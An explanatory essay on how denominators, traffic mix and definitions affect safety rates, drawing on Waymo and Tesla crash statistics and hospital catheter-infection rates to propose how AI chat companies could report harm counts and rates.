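Road safety researchers and hospitals have long divided harm by exposure, and they count injured people and infected patients rather than flagged text. Their records show the effects of mix and unit described so far. In one hospital case, the narrow rate, calculated only over people at risk, is the misleading one.

### Crashes per million miles

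The usual safety rate for a fleet of cars is the number of crashes per million miles driven, but some miles are much more dangerous than others. Freeways (motorways) have no junctions, few pedestrians or cyclists, and usually a barrier between the two directions of traffic. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the driverless taxi company Waymo, reports that the US death rate per mile in 2023 was 2.7 times as high on other roads as on freeways. Freeway risk also varies by city. Human drivers had 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta.

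Suppose a driverless fleet has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, where human drivers have 4, and 0.3 on freeways, where human drivers have 1.5. (All four figures are invented.) The fleet's rate is then 80% below the human rate on both kinds of road. In its first year, the fleet drives 100 million miles on city streets and has 80 injury crashes. In its second year, it drives the same number of street miles plus 100 million freeway miles, and has 110 injury crashes. Its overall rate falls by 31%, from 0.8 to 0.55, even though it became no safer on either kind of road. If the company still compares the fleet's overall rate with the human rate on city streets, the fleet's advantage seems to grow from 80% to 86%.

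### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and a comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

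The benchmark starts from state records of crashes and mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. This weighting is a form of standardisation.

Waymo also has to compare crashes of similar severity. It must report any contact that causes damage, while the human figures come from police reports, which miss an estimated 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing 32%. That correction increases the injury benchmark by nearly half, and without it the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also gives 82%, without any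 such correction, which makes the headline figure more believable.

Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look about 1.8 times as dangerous if it were compared with the crash rate instead.

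The 82% is an average over areas with very different benchmarks:

| Area | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| **All** | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

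San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes that human drivers would have had. The reduction in the other four areas is 73%. If Waymo moved cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its headline figure would get worse even if every car drove as well as before.

An outside study also found a large reduction, but with a different pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted crashes serious enough for a police report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*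 (2026).

San Francisco is thus Waymo's best city in the company's own figures and the weakest of these three in the institute's. The two studies cover different mileage and different grades of crash, so their results need not match. But Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is no better than its average. The San Francisco human benchmark is the first number to examine, because the 90% reduction there depends on it and it is more than three times as high as the one for Phoenix.

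Waymo describes its freeway mileage as limited and doesn't specify whether the 271.3 million miles include it. Since the benchmark excludes freeways, including them would make Waymo look safer by comparison, though probably not by much. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and had no injury crashes, Waymo's rate on streets would be 0.75 and the reduction would still be 80%.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are yearly averages. Waymo's cars also drive some miles with nobody inside to be hurt. These empty miles can't explain much of the reduction, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

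Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads. At that year's national rate per mile, 271 million miles of driving would involve only about three deaths. Scanlon and colleagues warn that performance in minor crashes may not predict performance in serious ones, because the two involve different kinds of collision. Waymo does report 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes.

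Waymo correctly points out that a growing fleet will have more crashes even if its rate falls. Whether a city has fewer crashes in total depends on how many human miles the fleet replaces. With a crash rate 18% of the human rate, the service adds crashes if more than 82% of its own miles would not otherwise have been driven. That seems unlikely for a taxi service, although passengers who switch from a bus or train do add car miles. Waymo wrongly applies a similar threshold to overall driving, saying it would have to increase by more than 80% before the service caused a net increase in crashes.

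### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how far their vehicles drive. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that the counts aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel, because manufacturers hold that information. The data therefore can't be used to compare manufacturers' safety, as Traffic Technology Today noted.

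Crash counts also depend on which crashes are detected, and counts for chat systems depend on detection too. Some cars send crash data to their manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA acknowledges that it may also count a crash twice if it can't match two reports of it.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* shows how little can be learned from crash counts alone. Its researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on and judged 22% of them serious enough for a police report. Of these more serious crashes, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Waymo had nearly nine times as many as Zoox, which could mean that its cars were more dangerous or that they drove much further. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other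 company's mileage was available. Before publishing the study, IIHS used it in a comment urging the regulator to require standardised reporting of miles.

Researchers can learn from crash reports without knowing mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, and it covers every company that files reports. The paper notes that this comparison does not measure crash rates.

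Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark. Yet Waymo had 88 of them where human drivers would have had 169. Their share is high because crashes at junctions fell even more, from an expected 404 to 15. Someone with only the crash reports might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are unusually prone to rear-end collisions.

Mileage is fairly easy to collect. MITRE (2025) pooled mileage from several manufacturers to study driver-assistance features. Although the manufacturers had recorded it in different ways, the results agreed with earlier research.

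### Tesla's comparisons and two attempts to adjust them

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must always supervise it. From 2018 to 2023, Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes with and without Autopilot each quarter. For most of that period, people used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways, so the comparison was partly between freeways and other roads.

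Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tried to adjust for this difference. In Tesla's reports up to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than in Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking. A study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of other miles. In a large study of American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

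If the freeway crash rate is set to 1, the expected rates from road type alone are:

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

driver alone: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

A system that made no difference to safety would therefore have a 37% lower crash rate just because of where people used it. After his adjustment, Goodall found that Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

Even the 10% depends on which crashes the analyst uses to measure how much safer freeways are. The table repeats the calculation with two other ratios, one from the same study of American drivers and one from the national death rates that Scanlon and colleagues report:

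| Crashes used to compare roads | Rate off freeways ÷ rate on freeways | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployments | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable crashes | 2.01 | 9% lower (Goodall: 10%) |
| Deaths | 2.7 | 12% higher |

Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. Goodall chose the broader category because Tesla said that this definition covers nearly any crash above about 12 miles per hour. The first row seems closer to the wording of the definition, but its ratio comes from only about nine crashes. Without Tesla's own crash rates by type of road, these data can't show whether Autopilot made driving safer.

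Goodall also adjusted for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners. If Tesla's drivers had the same mix of ages as American drivers in general, its reported crash rates would be 11% higher. This matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, but Goodall couldn't complete such a comparison because Tesla's definition of a crash didn't clearly match any category in the national data.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past figures and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without, into a single category. The merged rate is a weighted average, so it should lie between the two original rates. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that it was higher than both in eight of eleven quarters. Tesla had also removed duplicate crashes and invalid mileage, which could account for some of the discrepancy.

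In the first quarter of 2020, the merged rate did lie between the two original rates, at 61.3 crashes per 100 million miles compared with 44.1 and 64.1. But that would mean people drove more than six times as far with the safety features off as with them on, which is hard to believe because automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. Missing data may explain the result, but outsiders couldn't check because Tesla published neither its crash counts nor its total mileage.

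Faulty mileage data may have misled the regulator as well. In 2017, NHTSA announced that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was installed. Researchers sued for the underlying data and repeated the analysis. In *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, they conclude that the finding was not well-founded, because there were problems with the recorded mileage at installation.

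### Infections per 1,000 catheter-days

The risk of infection from a urinary catheter, a tube that drains a patient's bladder, grows with each day the catheter stays in. US hospitals therefore use a standard rate of infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one patient with a catheter for one day counts as one catheter-day. In the terms used for chat systems, this is a failure rate within the at-risk group, so patients without catheters can't dilute it.

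Suppose a hospital has 12 infections in 4,000 catheter-days, a rate of 3.0 per 1,000 catheter-days. Doctors then remove the catheters that patients don't need. In the next period there are 8 infections in 2,000 catheter-days, a rate of 4.0. The rate rose by a third even though there were four fewer infections.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-days | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Catheter-days | 4,000 | 2,000 |
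| Infections | 12 | 8 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 12 | 8 |

The infection rate can rise without care getting worse for anyone, because patients who can do without a catheter are often healthier than those who can't. If the 2,000 unneeded catheter-days had caused 4 of the original 12 infections, the rate for those days was 2.0 per 1,000, and the rate for the remaining patients was 4.0 both before and after the change. The overall rate then rose only because the hospital improved its care by removing unneeded catheters, which changed the mix of patients counted.

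The last row of the table uses a population-based rate, which divides infections by all patient-days, including those without a catheter. The two rates are linked by the device utilisation ratio, the share of patient-days on which a patient has a catheter:

infections per patient-day = device utilisation ratio × infections per catheter-day

This is the same equation as overall rate = at-risk share × failure rate.

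Wright, Kharasch and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, observed the effect in a group of hospitals that were trying to use fewer catheters. The catheter utilisation ratio fell from 0.36 to 0.28, and infections fell 18%, from 28.2 to 23.2 per 10,000 patient-days. Infections per 1,000 catheter-days rose 6%, from 7.79 to 8.28. That rise could easily be chance (p = 0.47), but even a flat rate would have hidden the improvement. Wright and colleagues warn that the standard rate may reward hospitals that make no effort to reduce catheter use.

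Fakih, Greene and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing a population-based outcome measure to evaluate the effect of interventions*, proposed reporting infections per 10,000 patient-days alongside the standard rate per catheter-day. They simulated 100 programmes with a wide range of effects on catheter use and infection risk. Infections fell in 93 of them, but the rate per catheter-day rose in 25 of those 93. That proportion depends on the effects they chose to simulate, so it doesn't estimate how often real programmes look like failures.

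Real programmes don't always produce the paradox. In *Effect of a Female External Urinary Catheter*, an intensive care unit gave women an external device in place of some internal catheters. Catheter use fell, and infections fell from 3.14 to 1.42 per 1,000 catheter-days. The drop was larger when measured by patient-days, from 8.0 to 2.8 infections per 10,000 patient-days. *Presence of a Physician Safety Champion* reports that catheter use fell in a children's intensive care unit with no significant change in the infection rate per catheter-day.

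Fakih, Gould and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Infection*, still consider the standard rate especially useful for following a unit over time if its catheter use and testing habits are stable. They recommend publishing the utilisation ratio as well, because catheters also cause injuries and keep patients in bed. However, the ratio treats one patient with a catheter for ten days the same as five patients with catheters for two days each, because both add up to ten catheter-days, though the risks may differ.

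### Miles, patient-days and conversations

The hospital result also applies to chat systems wherever a company can change how often risky situations arise. Suppose 10,000 conversations a week show emotional reliance on a chatbot, and the chatbot responds badly in 1,000 of them. A redesign prevents half of these conversations, mostly the milder ones, and the chatbot responds badly in 700 of the remaining 5,000. The failure rate rises from 10% to 14%, although 300 fewer conversations go wrong each week. A company judged only on its failure rate would have a reason not to make that change.

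As with driverless cars, a chatbot's safety rate needs a comparison with similar use, and the choice of comparison can affect the result as much as the system does. But chat companies have no equivalent of Waymo's human benchmark. A person who takes a driverless taxi would often have gone by car anyway, and states record how often cars crash. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might otherwise have called a helpline, searched the web or told nobody, and no public record gives the harm rate for that mix of alternatives.

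Cars and hospitals also have an advantage in their numerators. It is clear whether an airbag has deployed, and police and insurers keep records that the operator doesn't control. Infections are less clear-cut. *Catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (Press and Metlay, 2013) describes how the official rate fell after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped counting patients who had bacteria in their urine but no symptoms. Related measures hardly changed, so the drop probably didn't reflect better care. A chat company can produce the same kind of drop by rewriting its classifier's instructions.

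The safety rates of AI systems differ most from those of driverless cars and hospitals in their denominators. A mile and a patient-day mean the same thing whoever reports them, even though a freeway mile is safer than a street mile and a day in intensive care is riskier than a day on a ward. A "conversation", however, is whatever the company's software stores as one. Suppose a service has 100 harmful exchanges in a million conversations. It then starts a new conversation whenever a user has been away for an hour, which divides the same messages into 1.5 million conversations. If no harmful exchange is split, the rate falls from 100 per million to about 67.

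## Choosing a denominator for a safety claim

Because each company decides what it stores as a conversation, chat systems have no standard denominator, and a reader has to start from the question that a safety claim is supposed to answer. Most published claims concern one of four questions:

| Question | Measure | Example of use | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm occurs? | Absolute count in a stated period | A helpline plans its staffing | Whether the system got worse or people just used it more |
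| How risky is one use? | Rate per conversation, or per task for an agent | A business decides whether to adopt the system | The number of victims |
| How likely is a person to be affected? | Share of users affected over a stated period | A parent decides whether a child should have an account | Repeated harm to the same person |
| Did the safeguard improve? | Failure rate among at-risk conversations, on fixed traffic | A regulator checks a company's claim about an update | Changes in how often at-risk conversations arise |

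OpenAI and the newspapers disagreed over "extremely rare" partly because the company was thinking of the risk per conversation, while the newspapers were counting people.

Testing a safeguard on fixed traffic usually means replaying old conversations with the new model. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The method's forecasts of live rates had a median error of 1.5×, so a forecast 20% below the old model's rate is only weak evidence that users will see a fall. If the safeguard works by preventing at-risk conversations, the company also needs a count of failures, because the failure rate among the remaining at-risk conversations can rise while harm falls, as happened with the infection rate per catheter-day.

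### A rate limit and a count limit

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will cause no more than 1 harm per 100,000 conversations. At 40 million conversations a month, that allows 400 harms a month. A promise of no more than 400 harms a month would be equally strict at first, but the two limits would differ as soon as use changed.

| Conversations per month | Harms allowed by a limit of 1 per 100,000 | Rate allowed by a limit of 400 harms |
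|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 80 | 5 per 100,000 |
| 40 million | 400 | 1 per 100,000 |
| 200 million | 2,000 | 0.2 per 100,000 |

When use grows fivefold, the rate limit allows five times as many harms, and the count limit becomes five times as strict per conversation. If use doubled every year, the company would have to halve its harm rate every year to stay within the count limit. If use shrank, the company would have less incentive to keep its harm rate low. At 8 million conversations, the rate could rise to five times its original level without breaking the count limit.

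A company can meet a count limit by making the system safer or by turning users away. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing the response according to which trend is driving the harm. If exposure is growing fastest, controls on deployment or access may work best, but if harm per use is the main problem, the priority is addressing its cause.

### The disagreement over rates and counts

Rates allow a fair comparison between services of different sizes. If a large chatbot causes 400 harms in 200 million conversations a month and a small one causes 40 in 1 million, the small one is 20 times as dangerous per conversation, even though it causes a tenth as many harms. If all the large chatbot's users moved to the small one, the monthly total would rise from 440 harms to about 8,000. A limit on the count of harms could cause some of that movement if it forced the large chatbot to turn people away.

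Growth also has benefits, since most of the additional conversations presumably help someone and some may replace a more dangerous source of advice. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis has to consider net harm, the harm from AI minus any harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes.

One argument for counts is that a victim's injury is no smaller because other people use the service safely. If a chatbot grows from 40 million to 200 million conversations a month at a constant rate of 1 harm per 100,000, it causes 1,600 more harms every month. The workload of hospitals and helplines also depends on how many people need them, whatever the rate. A company with five times the traffic often has more money to spend on safety, so it isn't obviously unfair to expect a lower risk per use from it.

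Both sides can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree, partly over the factual question of what the new users would otherwise have done. If the additional 160 million conversations would otherwise have taken place on a rival system with 2 harms per 100,000, they would have caused 3,200 harms there instead of 1,600 here, so the growth prevented 1,600 harms. If the new users would otherwise have done something harmless, the growth caused 1,600 harms. Usually nobody has the data to tell which is true.

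The rest of the disagreement is about a moral question, whether benefits to some people can make up for harm to others. The argument for rates is more persuasive when the person taking the risk also gets the benefit, as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice knowing that it could be wrong. It is much less persuasive when the victim is a third party, such as the target of a scam that someone wrote with the chatbot. A rate limit is hard to defend for a harm that must not happen even once.

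For more ordinary harms, a company could adopt both limits, with the count limit triggering a review instead of automatically stopping growth. There is a precedent in road safety. WSDOT's *Performance measure 1* (2025), from Washington State's transport department, gives 2026 targets of no more than 470.1 road deaths (a five-year average) and no more than 0.800 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The count limit is stricter if people drive more than about 59 billion miles a year, and the rate limit is stricter if they drive less. The rate limit alone would allow 520 deaths at 65 billion miles, but only 400 at 50 billion.

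### How a rate can move without a change in safety

The examples below all start from the same month, with 400 harms to 400 different people, 40 million conversations and 10 million active users. That is 1 harm per 100,000 conversations, or 40 affected people per million users. The number of harms stays at 400 in every row.

| Change | Effect on the rate | Growth or gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds a spreadsheet assistant with 40 million harmless conversations | 1.0 → 0.5 per 100,000 | Ordinary growth |
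| The denominator now includes 160 million automated calls | 1.0 → 0.2 per 100,000 | Growth if customers' new agents make the calls, gaming if the company adds its own background calls |
| The software starts a new conversation after an hour's absence, which turns 40 million conversations into 60 million | 1.0 → 0.67 per 100,000 | Often an ordinary product change, gaming if done to lower the rate |
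| "Active" now means opening the app instead of sending a message, which turns 10 million users into 16 million | 40 → 25 per million users | Gaming if the company chose the definition for the safety figure |
| The denominator now includes 60 million business conversations that nobody inspects | 1.0 → 0.4 per 100,000 | Gaming if deliberate, and an error in any case |

A reasonable test is whether the company would have made the change if it published no safety figures. It would have launched the spreadsheet assistant anyway, but it probably would not have added the short calls its own software makes to title each chat, because no user asked for them and they have little to do with the risk of a conversation.

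Motives are hard to prove from outside, and a change made for innocent reasons can still mislead. If the company launches the spreadsheet assistant for ordinary commercial reasons but then announces that its safety team halved the harm rate, the announcement is false. An innocent change can also make a rate look worse. If the company deletes 2 million fake accounts, the share of users affected rises from 40 to 50 per million.

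Uninspected traffic is a different problem from dilution by safe traffic, because nobody knows whether it is safe. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company doesn't keep their conversations. If the company divides the harms it found elsewhere by a total that includes these conversations, it in effect assumes they contain no harm. If their true rate is also 1 per 100,000, they contain 600 harms, and the company has reported only 400 of the real total of 1,000. It should leave this traffic out of the denominator and state how much there is.

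Business and consumer traffic are also hard to separate. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that employees with access to an approved AI tool may still use a personal account for some questions. Those conversations count as consumer chat, so a company that tightens its rules on personal accounts could shift the traffic mix without anyone changing what they ask.

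### What existing guidance specifies

Guidance on safety performance indicators in transport usually specifies a denominator. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes sample indicators for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. One sample target is at most 0.30 incursions per 100,000 aircraft movements, with a 5% reduction each year. Because the target is a rate, an airport whose traffic grew by more than about 5.3% a year could meet it every year while its number of incursions rose.

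Another of the samples sets a minimum for reports of hazards such as poor signs and markings. Reports should rise by 15–25% a year until reporting stabilises, and then stay at or above 5 per 10,000 movements. More reports are welcome here because they suggest staff are noticing problems. An AI company could treat reports from its users the same way, provided it kept them separate from its estimate of how much harm occurs.

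The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) goes further and requires both counts and rates. Every state must set yearly targets for five measures: the number and rate of deaths, the number and rate of serious injuries, and the number of pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users killed or seriously injured. FHWA's guidance sets the denominator for both rates at 100 million vehicle miles and specifies the formulas and the source of each figure.

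To pass, a state needs only four of the five measures to meet their target or improve on the baseline. A growing state could therefore have more road deaths than before and still pass, as long as the death rate and the other three measures improved.

FHWA uses five-year averages, which smooth out chance variation but respond slowly. If a state had 500 deaths a year for five years and then 400, the average would fall only to 480. Such a long average would be of little use for a chatbot whose number of users nearly tripled in 2025. Quarterly figures with a stated margin of error would suit it better.

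European AI law is much vaguer. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse "relevant data" on their performance throughout their lifetime, but doesn't specify a denominator. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities, so a provider's figures may omit some police use. The European Commission must adopt guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could specify denominators there. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the monitoring provision in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't specify a method of analysis either.

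For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao and colleagues examined the state of monitoring by reviewing 87 papers and drawing on three workshops held in 2025. Workshop participants described a lack of standards and were often unsure what to measure. One participant complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring. According to one of the papers, performance figures can mislead without standard metrics. The NIST report catalogues such problems but doesn't prescribe a denominator.

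There is some demand for better figures. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 AI risk and safety professionals, and 95% said they would use other people's estimates of harm and exposure if the methods were sound. But 29 of the 44 had taken part in the project's consultations, so they were probably more interested than most.

### A minimum report

A company could let readers check most claims about a deployed system by publishing six things for each period:

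1. The absolute count of harms.
2. The overall rate, with its denominator.
3. The rate in each stratum, with the stratum's share of traffic.
4. A standardised rate, with the fixed shares behind it.
5. The definitions of a harm, a conversation, an active user and an at-risk conversation, the share of traffic inspected, and a dated history of changes.
6. The uncertainty of each estimate, calculated by user.

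The numerical part might look like this for an invented chatbot that grows fivefold in a year:

| Monthly figure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40 million | 200 million |
| Harms | 400 | 842 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations, overall | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Consumer chat | 1.30 (390 in 30 million) | 1.17 (702 in 60 million) |
| Coding | 0.10 (10 in 10 million) | 0.10 (140 in 140 million) |
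| Standardised on first-year shares | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A company that published only the overall rate could announce a 58% fall, even though the standardised rate fell by only 10% and the number of harms more than doubled. As in the two-quarter example, most of the fall in the overall rate comes from coding. The chatbot is well within a limit of 1 harm per 100,000 conversations but far above a fixed limit of 400 harms.

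Even the 10% fall in consumer chat's rate may be due to chance. Suppose each affected user experienced three harms, so that the 390 harms in the first year involved 130 people and the 702 in the second involved 234. If the analysis treats these people as the independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a 27% fall to a 12% rise. Treating every harm as independent would give a narrower interval, from a 20% fall to a 2% rise.

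The history of definitions matters because errors often cancel in a comparison over time. If a detector always misses a quarter of harms, the trend is still correct. Mengesha and colleagues stress that this works only if the measurement method stays fixed. When a company changes a definition, the history should therefore give one month's figures under both versions. For the change in the meaning of "active", these would be 40 and 25 affected people per million users, and readers could multiply older figures by 25/40 for a rough comparison.

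### Secrecy, privacy and small numbers

Companies could object that such a report gives away commercial secrets, and to some extent it does. Anyone can divide the count by the rate to find the total, so 842 harms at 0.421 per 100,000 means 200 million conversations. With only two strata, the rates reveal the traffic mix as well, even if the company withholds it:

share of consumer chat = (overall rate − coding rate) ÷ (consumer chat rate − coding rate)

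For the second year, this is (0.421 − 0.10) ÷ (1.17 − 0.10), or 30%. A competitor might find that figure valuable.

The objection is weak for total use, because companies such as OpenAI and Waymo announce that figure themselves, but it is stronger for each product's share. A company could publish only the standardised rate and have an independent auditor confirm it using the shares. It could also publish the count as an index, with the first year set to 100 and the second at about 211. Readers could combine the index with the overall rate to work out that use had grown fivefold, but not how large the service was. Delaying the figures by six months would make them less useful to competitors and still let the public check a trend.

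Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because calculating the share of users affected requires linking each person's conversations. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, timestamps and activity details in an incident report could help an outsider identify an unnamed user. Privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent a company from sharing logs at all.

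The company could instead link conversations for only a random panel of 100,000 accounts, follow them for a month, count how many had at least one harmful conversation, and then delete the links. If 200 accounts were affected, the estimate would be 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17% to 0.23%. Since the panel consists of accounts, the interval already allows for repeated harms to the same account. Someone would still have to hold sensitive labels on 100,000 people for a month, so the company would need strict limits on access, and preferably the users' consent. If only some users consented, the panel might no longer represent the rest.

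Small strata produce noisy rates. If a product has 4 harms in one quarter and 9 in the next, with the same amount of use, the rate has more than doubled. But even if the underlying risk hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in four.

Often a stratum's rate is noisy only because the company sampled too little of it. The company can then sample that stratum more heavily, as Williams and colleagues propose for risky conversations. If a product has too little traffic even for that, the company can combine several quarters. It should set the threshold for combining data in advance, so that it can't merge a stratum with others just because the result was bad.

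FHWA faced the same objection in the rulemaking for its 2016 road safety measures. Supporters of a separate measure for pedestrians and cyclists pointed out that pedestrian and cyclist deaths had been rising while total road deaths fell, and that they made up 16% of road deaths in 2012. The association of state highway officials and 23 states opposed a separate measure because they wanted to have few measures and to spend money wherever it would save the most lives. Several also argued that data on how much people walk and cycle were too poor. About 99% of the letters FHWA received supported the separate measure, many of them from organised campaigns.

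FHWA considered requiring states only to report the figures, but decided that reporting without targets would not hold them to account in the same way. The measure it adopted combines deaths with serious injuries, which Michigan had suggested to make small numbers less volatile. It is a plain count, so it doesn't depend on the missing data about walking and cycling. An AI company could likewise publish the number of serious failures it finds in conversations with teenagers, even if it doesn't know how many of its users are teenagers.
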